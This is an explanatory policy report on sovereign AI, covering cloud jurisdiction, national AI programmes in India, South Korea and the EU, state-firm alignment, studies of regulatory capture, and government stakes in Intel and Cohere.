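Many governments worry about the cloud layer because of an American law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. It allows American authorities with a warrant or similar legal order to compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data they hold at home or abroad. The law covers data the company controls, so a server in Toronto or Frankfurt gives no protection if an American company can open its files. In November 2025 the Canadian government warned in a white paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Chatham House notes that China also requires companies that store data there to give the state access.

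Microsoft, Google and Amazon now sell "sovereign" clouds to customers with these concerns. In the simplest version, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical restrictions. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the restrictions do not put customers beyond the reach of American law.

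Some clouds use American technology but have a local operator. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and French telecoms and IT companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. American authorities have much less power over these operators because they are French. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers weaker legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, although all its staff live in the EU.

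Defence and intelligence agencies often want a cloud with no connection to the supplier's network, and sometimes none to the internet. The supplier should then be unable to switch it off remotely, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. An isolated cloud will become outdated unless somebody brings in updates.

### A data centre with American and Chinese suppliers

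Suppose a government builds a national data centre, fills it with Nvidia chips, hires an American cloud company to run it and installs a Chinese open-weight model. The government owns the building, all its data stays in the country, and no single foreign state supplies everything.

| | Can they stop the service? | Can they read the data? | Can they change the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
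| Host government | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, within its own laws | Yes, if it has engineers who can retrain the model |
| American cloud company | Yes, at once | Yes, unless technical restrictions prevent it | Yes, by replacing the model or altering its settings |
| US government | Yes, by an order to the cloud company | Yes, by a CLOUD Act order to the cloud company | Only through the cloud company |
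| Nvidia | Not at once, but it can refuse new chips and support | Not in normal operation | No |
| Chinese developer | No | Not in normal operation | Only before release |

The Chinese model would probably attract the most suspicion, yet its developer has the least continuing power, because the weights are on the government's machines and send nothing back to China. The developer's only remaining influence is what it put in during training, such as slanted answers to political questions, which the government can try to correct with further training. A hidden flaw would be harder to correct because testers might never find it.

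The cloud company is the biggest risk, because it can stop the service on its own initiative as well as on Washington's orders. As an example of a company acting on its own initiative, Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft's decision in 2025 to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. Encryption protects stored files better than it protects the questions people put to the model, since the model normally needs readable text. Some chips can seal off data while they process it, but the government would have to trust the chipmaker's design.

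This government would therefore gain more by replacing its American operator with a local one than by replacing the Chinese model with a French one. A local operator would remove the quickest way to shut the service down, along with most of the CLOUD Act's reach. The government would still need foreign chips to expand.

### What governments are building

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for mixed arrangements like this one and argues that every real AI stack is a mixture. It compares why five countries want sovereign AI and which layers each builds at home. The United States and China mainly pursue their national interest, and both export whole AI stacks. China's Zhipu AI, for example, sells governments Chinese models along with hardware to run them on site. France wants independence from both countries, but the French company Mistral is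 building its data centres with Nvidia, an American company. Singapore seeks influence through its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, while using American and Chinese cloud companies. India has all these motives and relies heavily on American chips and clouds. The comparison draws on national documents and leaders' statements, so it shows what the countries intend better than what they have achieved.

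CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It includes a project only if a government backs it with money or other resources, gives a strategic reason for it, and makes more than a token effort. Where budgets are public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data. The index also includes projects that governments have announced but not yet built.

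By June 2026 the count had reached 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU, 41 of them new that year. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 59 per cent of them in infrastructure, 32 per cent in models and 9 per cent in data. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds, although these totals mix plans with money already spent. The project count doesn't reflect this concentration, because Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud and a $4.2 million computing centre at the University of Cape Town each count as one project.

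Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies take part in at least half. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, appears in 14 of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from. Chinese models were rare in these projects before 2025 and now appear in six countries. About 40 per cent of model projects train their models from scratch, a new high, but CNAS judges all the resulting models to be far behind the frontier.

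The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August. This may not mean that dependence is falling, because some of these projects have not named their suppliers. Spain's 1HealthAI, a computing centre for medical research, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify its chips. If the chips are Nvidia's, the project will be reclassified as having a foreign partner. Because some suppliers are undisclosed, Nvidia's true share is probably above 45 per cent.

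1HealthAI, one of the EU's "AI factories", has a budget of about $97 million. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would be far larger. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Commission plans seven of them for about €30 billion, or more than €4 billion each. A year earlier, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called for sovereignty criteria in choosing the gigafactories and for a European preference in public procurement, complaining that Europe in practice prefers non-European suppliers. Such criteria could put European companies in charge of running the gigafactories, which would address the most immediate risks, but the gigafactories would still depend on American technology. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without that technology in the near term.

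### India and South Korea

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion. Private companies provide most of the computing and the government subsidises its use. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), 14 companies won bids to supply chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. The headline suggests that some of this capacity may serve foreign customers.

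By July 2026 India's government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is equivalent to about 1,060 chips running for a year. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained one model, A.X K1, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That training run used between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours, or 19 to 29 per cent of what India had approved for all 237 projects.

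India has also chosen 20 proposals for home-grown models. The start-up Sarvam has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and in November the government launched another family, Chariot-1, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam's larger model is about a twenty-seventh the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A second ANI report, *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), counted 62 prototypes and 20 working applications by August. In 2025 Singh and Sengupta worried that India was buying chips and collecting language data without connecting the two, which could leave both idle. As targets, they proposed keeping the chips busy more than 75 per cent of the time and using more than 40 per cent of booked hours on Indian-language data.

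In June 2025, South Korea launched a contest to build a national AI model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams started, and the government dropped two in January 2026. It then added a start-up called Motif but dropped it in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

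*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The science ministry said this was the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 marks, with 35 for expert assessments and 25 for users' opinions, and the ministry found Motif's model less usable. The remaining teams will share in government support of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). An official cited in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) estimated that renting these for six months would cost about 120 billion won (roughly $90 million).

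The decision makes sense if the aim is AI that Korean companies and public offices will use, but it is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent target. Upstage's score of 37 is about two-thirds of the 55 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in October, and the best American models scored higher. The government has since acknowledged that the field has changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos. It still plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, but will start a separate frontier programme a month later with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes academics who doubt that the country needs both. One of them, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, pointed out that the original project was meant to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different again.

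South Korea has produced stronger models than India, while India has spread its support over many more users. Both still depend on American chips. South Korea's trouble with its target also shows the danger of measuring sovereignty against the world's best models. A model meant to reach 95 per cent of their performance can miss that target simply because they improve, whereas a translation tool for Ticino's officials stays useful after a better model appears.

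### Buying sovereignty from the companies it was meant to escape

Sovereign AI has become good business for American companies. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that it brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. They found that Nvidia "AI factories", or ready-made AI data centres, were under way or complete in 25 countries. Critics call this "sovereignty washing" because governments that set out to reduce their dependence on American technology end up buying more of it.

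Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree. They surveyed public information on the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that these often change the form of dependence without ending it. A customer that builds everything around Nvidia would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to AMD or Intel, which are also American. OpenAI shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain, which Meinhardt and colleagues consider a serious setback for the country's plans. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's authors is a consultant to Google, so the criticism does not come from the companies' opponents.

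Using a local company does not necessarily end a country's dependence on foreign firms. Sarvam advertises a "full-stack" sovereign platform for India, but it works with the American company IBM to sell sovereign AI to government agencies and regulated businesses, according to IANS's *IBM partners Sarvam to strengthen India's sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026). Such a deal gives India some control if Indian staff run the system and could keep it going without IBM; otherwise, the main gain is an Indian brand name.

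### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with the Middle Eastern oil industry before nationalisation. Concession agreements gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land, and the companies described themselves as partners in building the nation. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to promote this story in Saudi Arabia. Yew and colleagues liken this story to Nvidia's promises to turn its customers into AI leaders. In Iran, a British oil company answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which kept the argument on technical details rather than on who should control the oil.

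Governments that nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts, because local workers had mostly learned to operate foreign machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. AI training programmes could have the same result. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, but skills in one company's tools may not transfer to another's. Commercial use of Nvidia's NeMo software for building models requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year, or $4.5 million a year for 1,000 chips. Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much lasting expertise they gain. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, does something similar when it scores suppliers on local training, salaries and research.

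The comparison is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues accept. Oil companies needed something that only the host country had, while AI companies mostly come to sell. A state buying AI therefore has less bargaining power than an oil state, unless it can offer cheap energy or a great deal of money. Nationalisation would also achieve less, because an oilfield can produce for decades, while a data centre that gets no new chips soon falls behind. But states buying AI have one big advantage that oil states lacked, because developers give away open-weight models.

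### The case for managed dependence

Most of these researchers consider full independence impossible and advise governments to choose their dependencies carefully. CNAS describes the realistic aim as "managing rather than eliminating dependencies". The advice suits the interests of CNAS, an American think tank that wants Washington to become the world's preferred partner in sovereign AI, but the figures on chips support it.

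Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, turn the advice into a mathematical model. A government divides its budget between data, compute, models and "norms" (making AI fit local languages and values). Each brings diminishing returns, and together they produce a sovereignty score. Data and compute also strengthen each other, so a country with plenty of chips and no usable data gains little control over its models. The government then chooses how open to be to foreign technology, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full openness). Openness brings benefits, again with diminishing returns, and a risk that rises in proportion. The best level is the point where a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit:

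O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and λp is the penalty for risk. Singh and Sengupta suggest an α of 0.7 for India. With that value, and with g set to 1 and k to 4 for illustration, the best level of openness is 0.35 when λp is 0.5 and 0.05 when λp is 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries should choose a position between isolation and full openness, but the formula alone does not establish this. With the same illustrative numbers, full openness is best when λp is 0.24 or less, and isolation is best when it is 1.2 or more. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real country. In the model, a government's sovereignty score for a given amount of computing is also the same wherever the chips come from, although the chips' origin is a large part of what sovereign AI is about.

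Spreading dependence among several suppliers reduces risk only if they can replace one another and are unlikely to be cut off together. A data centre that gets its chips, cloud service and model from three different suppliers needs all three. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 14 per cent. With three interchangeable suppliers of the same thing, the chance of losing them all would be only about 1 in 8,000. But suppliers in the same country may not act independently, since one order from the US government could stop Nvidia, AMD and Intel together. A government that fears such an order needs a second supplier outside the United States for each layer it cannot do without. French and Chinese models are already available. For advanced chips, the main alternative is Huawei, which makes only a small fraction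 of what Nvidia does.

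## What it means for a firm to be aligned with a state

A country that wants an AI supplier outside the United States has to consider who else has influence over that supplier. Huawei and Mistral are both private companies, but the Chinese government's influence over Huawei differs from the French government's influence over Mistral. A company can also gain influence over a government that comes to depend on its products.

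State–firm alignment is a lasting arrangement in which a company and its government advance each other's aims. The government may offer contracts, cheap electricity or lenient rules, and the company may offer military technology, jobs or national prestige. Their aims can differ, as when a company that wants profit and a government that wants better weapons serve each other for decades. State–firm alignment is distinct from AI alignment, which means making models act as intended, and a company very close to its government could still build models that do not act as intended.

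### Lobbying, champions, capture and ownership

Mistral's history helps to distinguish alignment from other ties between companies and governments. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied on Mistral's behalf for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the rules, according to *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). This was ordinary lobbying, though O was unusually well connected. A lobbyist tries to change a decision, may fail, and need not offer the government anything lasting in return.

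France also treats Mistral as a national champion, a private firm that a government favours because it expects the firm to serve national aims. The term describes only the government's side of the relationship. A champion can accept the help and still fail to serve those aims, for example by selling itself to a foreign buyer. Mistral and France would be aligned if Mistral served French aims in return, year after year.

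Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. O's lobbying would have led to capture if it had won an exemption that left the public worse off. The final Act regulates general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open ones, so critics alleging capture would have to show that those exemptions do harm and that lobbying produced them. Capture and alignment can exist separately. A government can buy heavily from a company it regulates strictly, and a foreign company can capture a regulator without doing anything for the country.

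Public ownership means that the state owns all or part of a company, and nationalisation is the act of taking ownership. An owner can usually replace the managers, but the managers of a state company may still pursue their own goals. A private company, on the other hand, may follow every hint from a government it fears. When government control grows in this way while ownership stays private, the process is called soft nationalisation.

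### Who acts and whose power changes

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other, whereas writers on big technology companies often describe a contest that one side must lose. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They classify actions by who acts and whether the other side gains or loses power, and give an example of each combination.

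| | The other side's power rises | The other side's power falls |
|---|---|---|
| The state acts | The Trump administration removes AI rules and backs the Stargate data-centre project | The EU imposes duties and fines on large platforms and AI companies |
| The company acts | DeepSeek supplies Chinese public services and follows state censorship rules | Meta's platforms carry foreign propaganda in the United States and dissent in Russia |

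In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed President Biden's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure by 2029. Singh and Reuel at one point call this an investment by the Department of Energy, but the companies were to provide the money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the bloc to assess their risks and submit to outside audits. A breach can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover.

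DeepSeek's models run in hundreds of Chinese products and government services, and the company follows Chinese rules that require it to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The company has also given the government a success to celebrate by catching up with American companies despite export controls.

Meta is the least convincing case. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, so the hostile act was Russia's, and Singh and Reuel accept that it is hard to say whether a company in this position undermines a state on purpose. Meta's effect on Russia is clearer. Its platforms spread news and opinions that the Russian government wanted to suppress, until the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The ban moved the relationship to another cell of the table, because the state was now reducing the company's power.

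A company and a state are aligned when each helps the other for some time. DeepSeek comes close, since the public bodies that use its models also give it a large market. Stargate on its own meets only half of this definition, because it shows how the government helped the companies but not how they helped the government.

Singh and Reuel do not measure how much power anyone gains, so their scheme cannot show which side gained more from a bargain. It also records only immediate effects. A company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may later be unable to manage without the company. Nor can a table of gains and losses in power show whether a company shares its government's aims, because a company can strengthen its government under protest.

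### Four ways for a government to obtain AI

Governments can choose how much they rely on companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study of nine governments, covers government efforts to develop AI infrastructure at any layer of the stack and identifies four approaches.

In outsourced provision, the government gets AI from private companies under contract. An American pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers computing and models that companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have largely donated. Outsourcing is quick, but officials learn little about the technology and may come to depend on a few suppliers.

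In networked collaboration, the government pays universities and non-profit institutes to do the work. Canada has three national AI institutes, and New York State put $275 million into Empire AI, a computing centre that universities share. This approach trains many researchers, but the networks struggle to match private companies' salaries and scale.

With a public option, the state builds and runs a service that anyone can choose instead of a private one. Companies as well as researchers can use Japan's ABCI supercomputer for a minimum payment of about $1,400. A public option keeps expertise inside the state but needs steady funding for years.

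The last approach, state–corporate fusion, depends on a government that already has a large presence in private business through investment funds and state-owned companies. Sitaraman and Parek place China and the United Arab Emirates in this category. Chinese national and local governments supply venture capital to AI start-ups and own stakes in some, and many founders went to the same universities as the officials they deal with. In the UAE, the chairman of the leading AI company, G42, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

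Most countries mix these approaches, so the labels describe individual programmes better than whole countries. The UAE, for example, relies on G42 and American companies for data centres, but a state research institute built its Falcon models.

A government that uses networks and public options can have a good deal of AI without a close tie to any AI developer, although it will still buy chips from a supplier. Outsourcing and fusion bring governments and companies much closer, and Sitaraman and Parek warn that either could lead to regulatory capture. An outsourcing contract can at least expire, but it becomes more like alignment once the government would find it painful to let that happen.

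### A test for alignment

Outsiders learn little about a company's relationship with its government when the two want the same thing. A company that would obey any order behaves the same as one that would obey none, as long as the government asks only for what the company already planned to do. A better test is to examine cases where their aims diverge, and see which side yields and what it loses by doing so.

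To judge a firm's alignment with a state, one has to find a decision on which the two wanted different results, and establish what each wanted before the argument began. The outcome then shows which side prevailed. It also matters what the loser gave up, what the winner lost in money, talent or trust to get its way, and whether the two went on working together.

If a company always gives way to its government when they disagree, the government controls it, regardless of who owns its shares. If the government always gives way and the public suffers as a result, the most likely explanation is that the company has captured it. The two are aligned as rough equals when each sometimes gives way and both still prefer the arrangement to ending it.

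The test misses the many cases in which one side gives way without a public dispute. A company may drop a plan because it guesses that officials would object, and an official may drop a rule because a company would fight it. Open disputes therefore understate the power of whichever side usually gets its way. The test is also of little use for G42, because its chairman is himself a government official.

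### Who gives way in China

One way the Chinese Communist Party can influence private companies is through party organisations inside them. Party rules call for one in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. The party uses these organisations to stay informed and convey its wishes, but they do not normally run a private business. Almost every large Chinese company has one, so its presence is weak evidence of how closely a particular company follows the party.

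The state also buys small shareholdings that carry special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The stake is valuable to the state because of the board seat, since 1 per cent carries almost no claim on profits.

Other measures are more like favours. In 2017 the science ministry began naming companies as national champions in a "national AI team", giving each a field to lead. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. By 2019 the team had 15 members. It did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which later came close to the frontier but had not yet been founded. Companies also gain from working for the state. Sitaraman and Parek cite research which found that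 firms with access to government surveillance data for building official AI tools later developed commercial products faster.

Controls on people are the newest and harshest instrument. China had long restricted foreign travel by academics, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026). In 2026 it extended the limits to leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. These details come from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The same month the government announced rules that allow exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial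 or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) accepts that Chinese technology companies and the state do not always want the same things, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is "in command", setting long-term strategy and directing private effort towards it. In CFR's view, the stability of this relationship is one of China's advantages in AI.

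The sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is the best recent test of whether a firm or its state prevails when their interests conflict. Manus's Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then sold the company to Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese government forced Meta to undo the purchase. The outcome supports CFR's view that the state prevails, since the founders and their investors had pursued their own interests as far as they could and the company had formally left China.

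However, Bloomberg's report suggests that the travel limits, which followed official alarm over the Manus sale, may push ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China for good and leaving early in their careers. The next company like Manus may therefore start abroad. The controls are good evidence of the state's power over AI companies. They are also fairly good evidence that the state does not trust them, since it would have little need to ask where engineers' children were travelling if it could count on the engineers' loyalty.

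Two other disagreements are harder to interpret. InternetUA also relays a report that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. If they did, they put their own products ahead of the state's concern for data security, but this is only a suspicion so far. Chinese companies have also stockpiled Nvidia chips, bought them on the black market and rented them abroad, although officials have urged them to buy Chinese ones. The companies have partly prevailed. The government may not mind very much, since it wants strong Chinese models as well as strong Chinese chips, and for now the models are easier to build with Nvidia's chips.

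China's leading AI companies are therefore aligned with the state, since they serve it and benefit from it, but the terms are very unequal. The relationship also looks less stable than CFR suggests. Outsiders can easily overestimate its stability because Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep their objections private.

### Who gives way in the United States

CFR concludes that the United States has not yet settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. Its main example is the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

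American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can take their government to court, criticise it in public and pay to elect its opponents. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The US government also has no party organisation inside these companies, and their engineers' families do not need its permission to go on holiday.

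The US government can make a firm comply quickly by giving it a specific order on security grounds, as it did with the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Anthropic lost sales by obeying, and the government lost some trust among customers abroad. CFR warns more generally that if the government oversteps or politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt less of it.

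On general rules, the companies seem to do better. OpenAI and Google welcomed the Trump administration's lighter approach, and both asked it to relax copyright limits on the material they use to train models. But this is weak evidence that the government gives way to them, because the administration favoured light regulation anyway. Showing that it does would require a case in which officials wanted a strict rule and companies talked them out of it, which is the kind of case researchers on regulatory capture look for.

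### What studies of capture have found

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he held that industries generally acquire their own regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. On this theory, established companies want strict rules, such as expensive licences, because these keep newcomers out. Later scholars have added the opposite case, in which companies weaken or prevent rules.

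Wei and colleagues combine both in their definition, which requires that a policy go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. A bad policy that no company sought does not count, and neither does successful lobbying for a good one. The definition leaves room for companies to advise governments, which they often have to do because they know the technology best.

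Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in AI policy, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees worried mainly about weak or absent regulation. Only three discussed using rules to shut out competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

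When asked how companies exert influence, the experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it shapes which problems officials think about, for instance by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Such a warning presents a commercial interest as a national one and may persuade officials who already fear China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. One interviewee recalled asking a group of researchers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

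Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. There was little policy to capture at the time, and much has changed since. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, and people who disagree about what regulation is for will disagree about when it has failed the public.

Birhane and colleagues, a team led from Trinity College Dublin, take a broader and more alarmed view. On their project page, they define corporate capture as a process in which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. They listed 27 patterns of capture, in five groups, and found 249 cases in 100 news articles. The most common concerned how people talk about AI (for example, claims that regulation stifles innovation) and the evasion or contested reading of existing laws on competition, privacy,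 copyright and labour.

Team members chose 25 of the articles from their own reading for dealing with regulation and capture. They sampled the other 75 from a much larger set of Reuters search results, covering periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the second, and the movement of people between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent. These differences are large, so the totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

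They also depend on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no pattern in common until they discussed it. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it does not show that another team would reach the same answers. Many of the 27 patterns, such as exaggerating what a product can do and complaining of unfair treatment, are tactics rather than results. A company can use both tactics and still lose the argument, and Wei and colleagues would not call that capture.

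Neither study can therefore show how common capture is. To measure that, researchers would need a list of regulatory decisions that included the ones where nothing went wrong. They would have to judge whether each decision harmed the public and show that it would have been different without the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues instead asked a small, non-random group which methods companies use, and Birhane and colleagues counted how often those methods appeared in the news. That count could include several cases from a well-publicised campaign that failed, but it would miss a private conversation that removed a clause from a draft law.

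Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have already captured American policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their catalogue of methods can help anyone investigating a particular decision, but the case for an emergency needs other evidence.

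## State ownership, investment screening and defence capital

Governments also influence AI companies through the money those companies raise. A government can buy shares, vet the private investors who want to buy them, or spend so heavily on defence that investors favour companies that can sell to armies. Owning shares gives it a claim on profits and perhaps a vote. Screening lets it turn an investor away without spending anything. Being a large military customer gives it a good deal of say in what start-ups build, even though it owns no shares in them.

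### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, the only American company that still makes advanced processors in its own factories. Wccftech, a technology news site, reports that the deal was for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded Intel. According to The Washington Times (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips.

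The US government got few rights beyond its financial claim on Intel. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel describing the stake as "passive ownership", with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government must also vote with Intel's board on most matters, which protects the directors from unhappy shareholders. The Chinese state got more rights with its 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's subsidiary, which came with a board seat.

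One term of the deal does give Intel a strong reason to keep its factories. For five years, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which makes the chips. At early November 2026 prices of about $55 a share, doing so would have brought the government nearly $8 billion at other shareholders' expense. But BetaNews notes that the deal also removed the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on earlier grants, which were a more direct way to recover public money.

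Intel may have had little choice but to accept the government's stake. Earlier that August Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* reports that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner has since sued the company's board and the Commerce Department over the stake. Court documents from the case indicate that the department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation, according to a WIRED report relayed in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. If this account is accurate, the government's power over Intel came from the grants it had not yet paid, and it had little need for a board seat.

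The US government's investment in Intel has done well so far, though the share price has swung widely. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the stake at about $61 billion at the shares' record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Trump said in September that the stake had made the government about "$60 billion", but even at the June peak the profit over the original $8.9 billion was only about $52 billion. The government lost roughly $10 billion on an earlier stake, in General Motors, which it acquired when it rescued the carmaker after the 2008 financial crisis. Some analysts cited by OPB also worried that companies hoping to please the president might order more chips from Intel than they otherwise would.

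### Canada and Britain buy into start-ups

In October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) puts this at about US$1.14 billion. A year earlier the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had promised to make Cohere "a Canadian champion", according to the news site BetaKit in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). BetaKit says the stake is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company.

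The Canadian government is investing in Cohere in return for commitments from the company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of extra computing infrastructure in Canada, both by 2030. Cohere must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. The government will pay in stages and check progress, so until the full amount is paid, it presumably has leverage because it can withhold later payments if Cohere breaks its commitments.

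The size of Canada's stake in Cohere matters less than the terms attached to it. Cohere (2026) hopes to raise C$7 billion in this funding round, and Canada would own around 4 per cent of the company at the C$35.7 billion valuation reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). Venture capitalists told BetaKit that they still did not know what milestones Cohere must meet or what control the government would have. The published commitments would allow a foreign company to buy Cohere and keep its headquarters in Toronto. Canada could try to block such a sale under its foreign investment law, whether or not it owned shares.

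Cohere is also fairly international for a national champion. Its other backers include Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026), also from BetaKit, reports that Cohere was about to complete its purchase of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. These ties fit Carney's aim of an alliance of middle powers. They also mean that Canada is buying a small share of a company that still needs American chips. The C$1.6 billion is less than half a per cent of the $300 billion or more that, according to Bego's Chatham House paper, the largest American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

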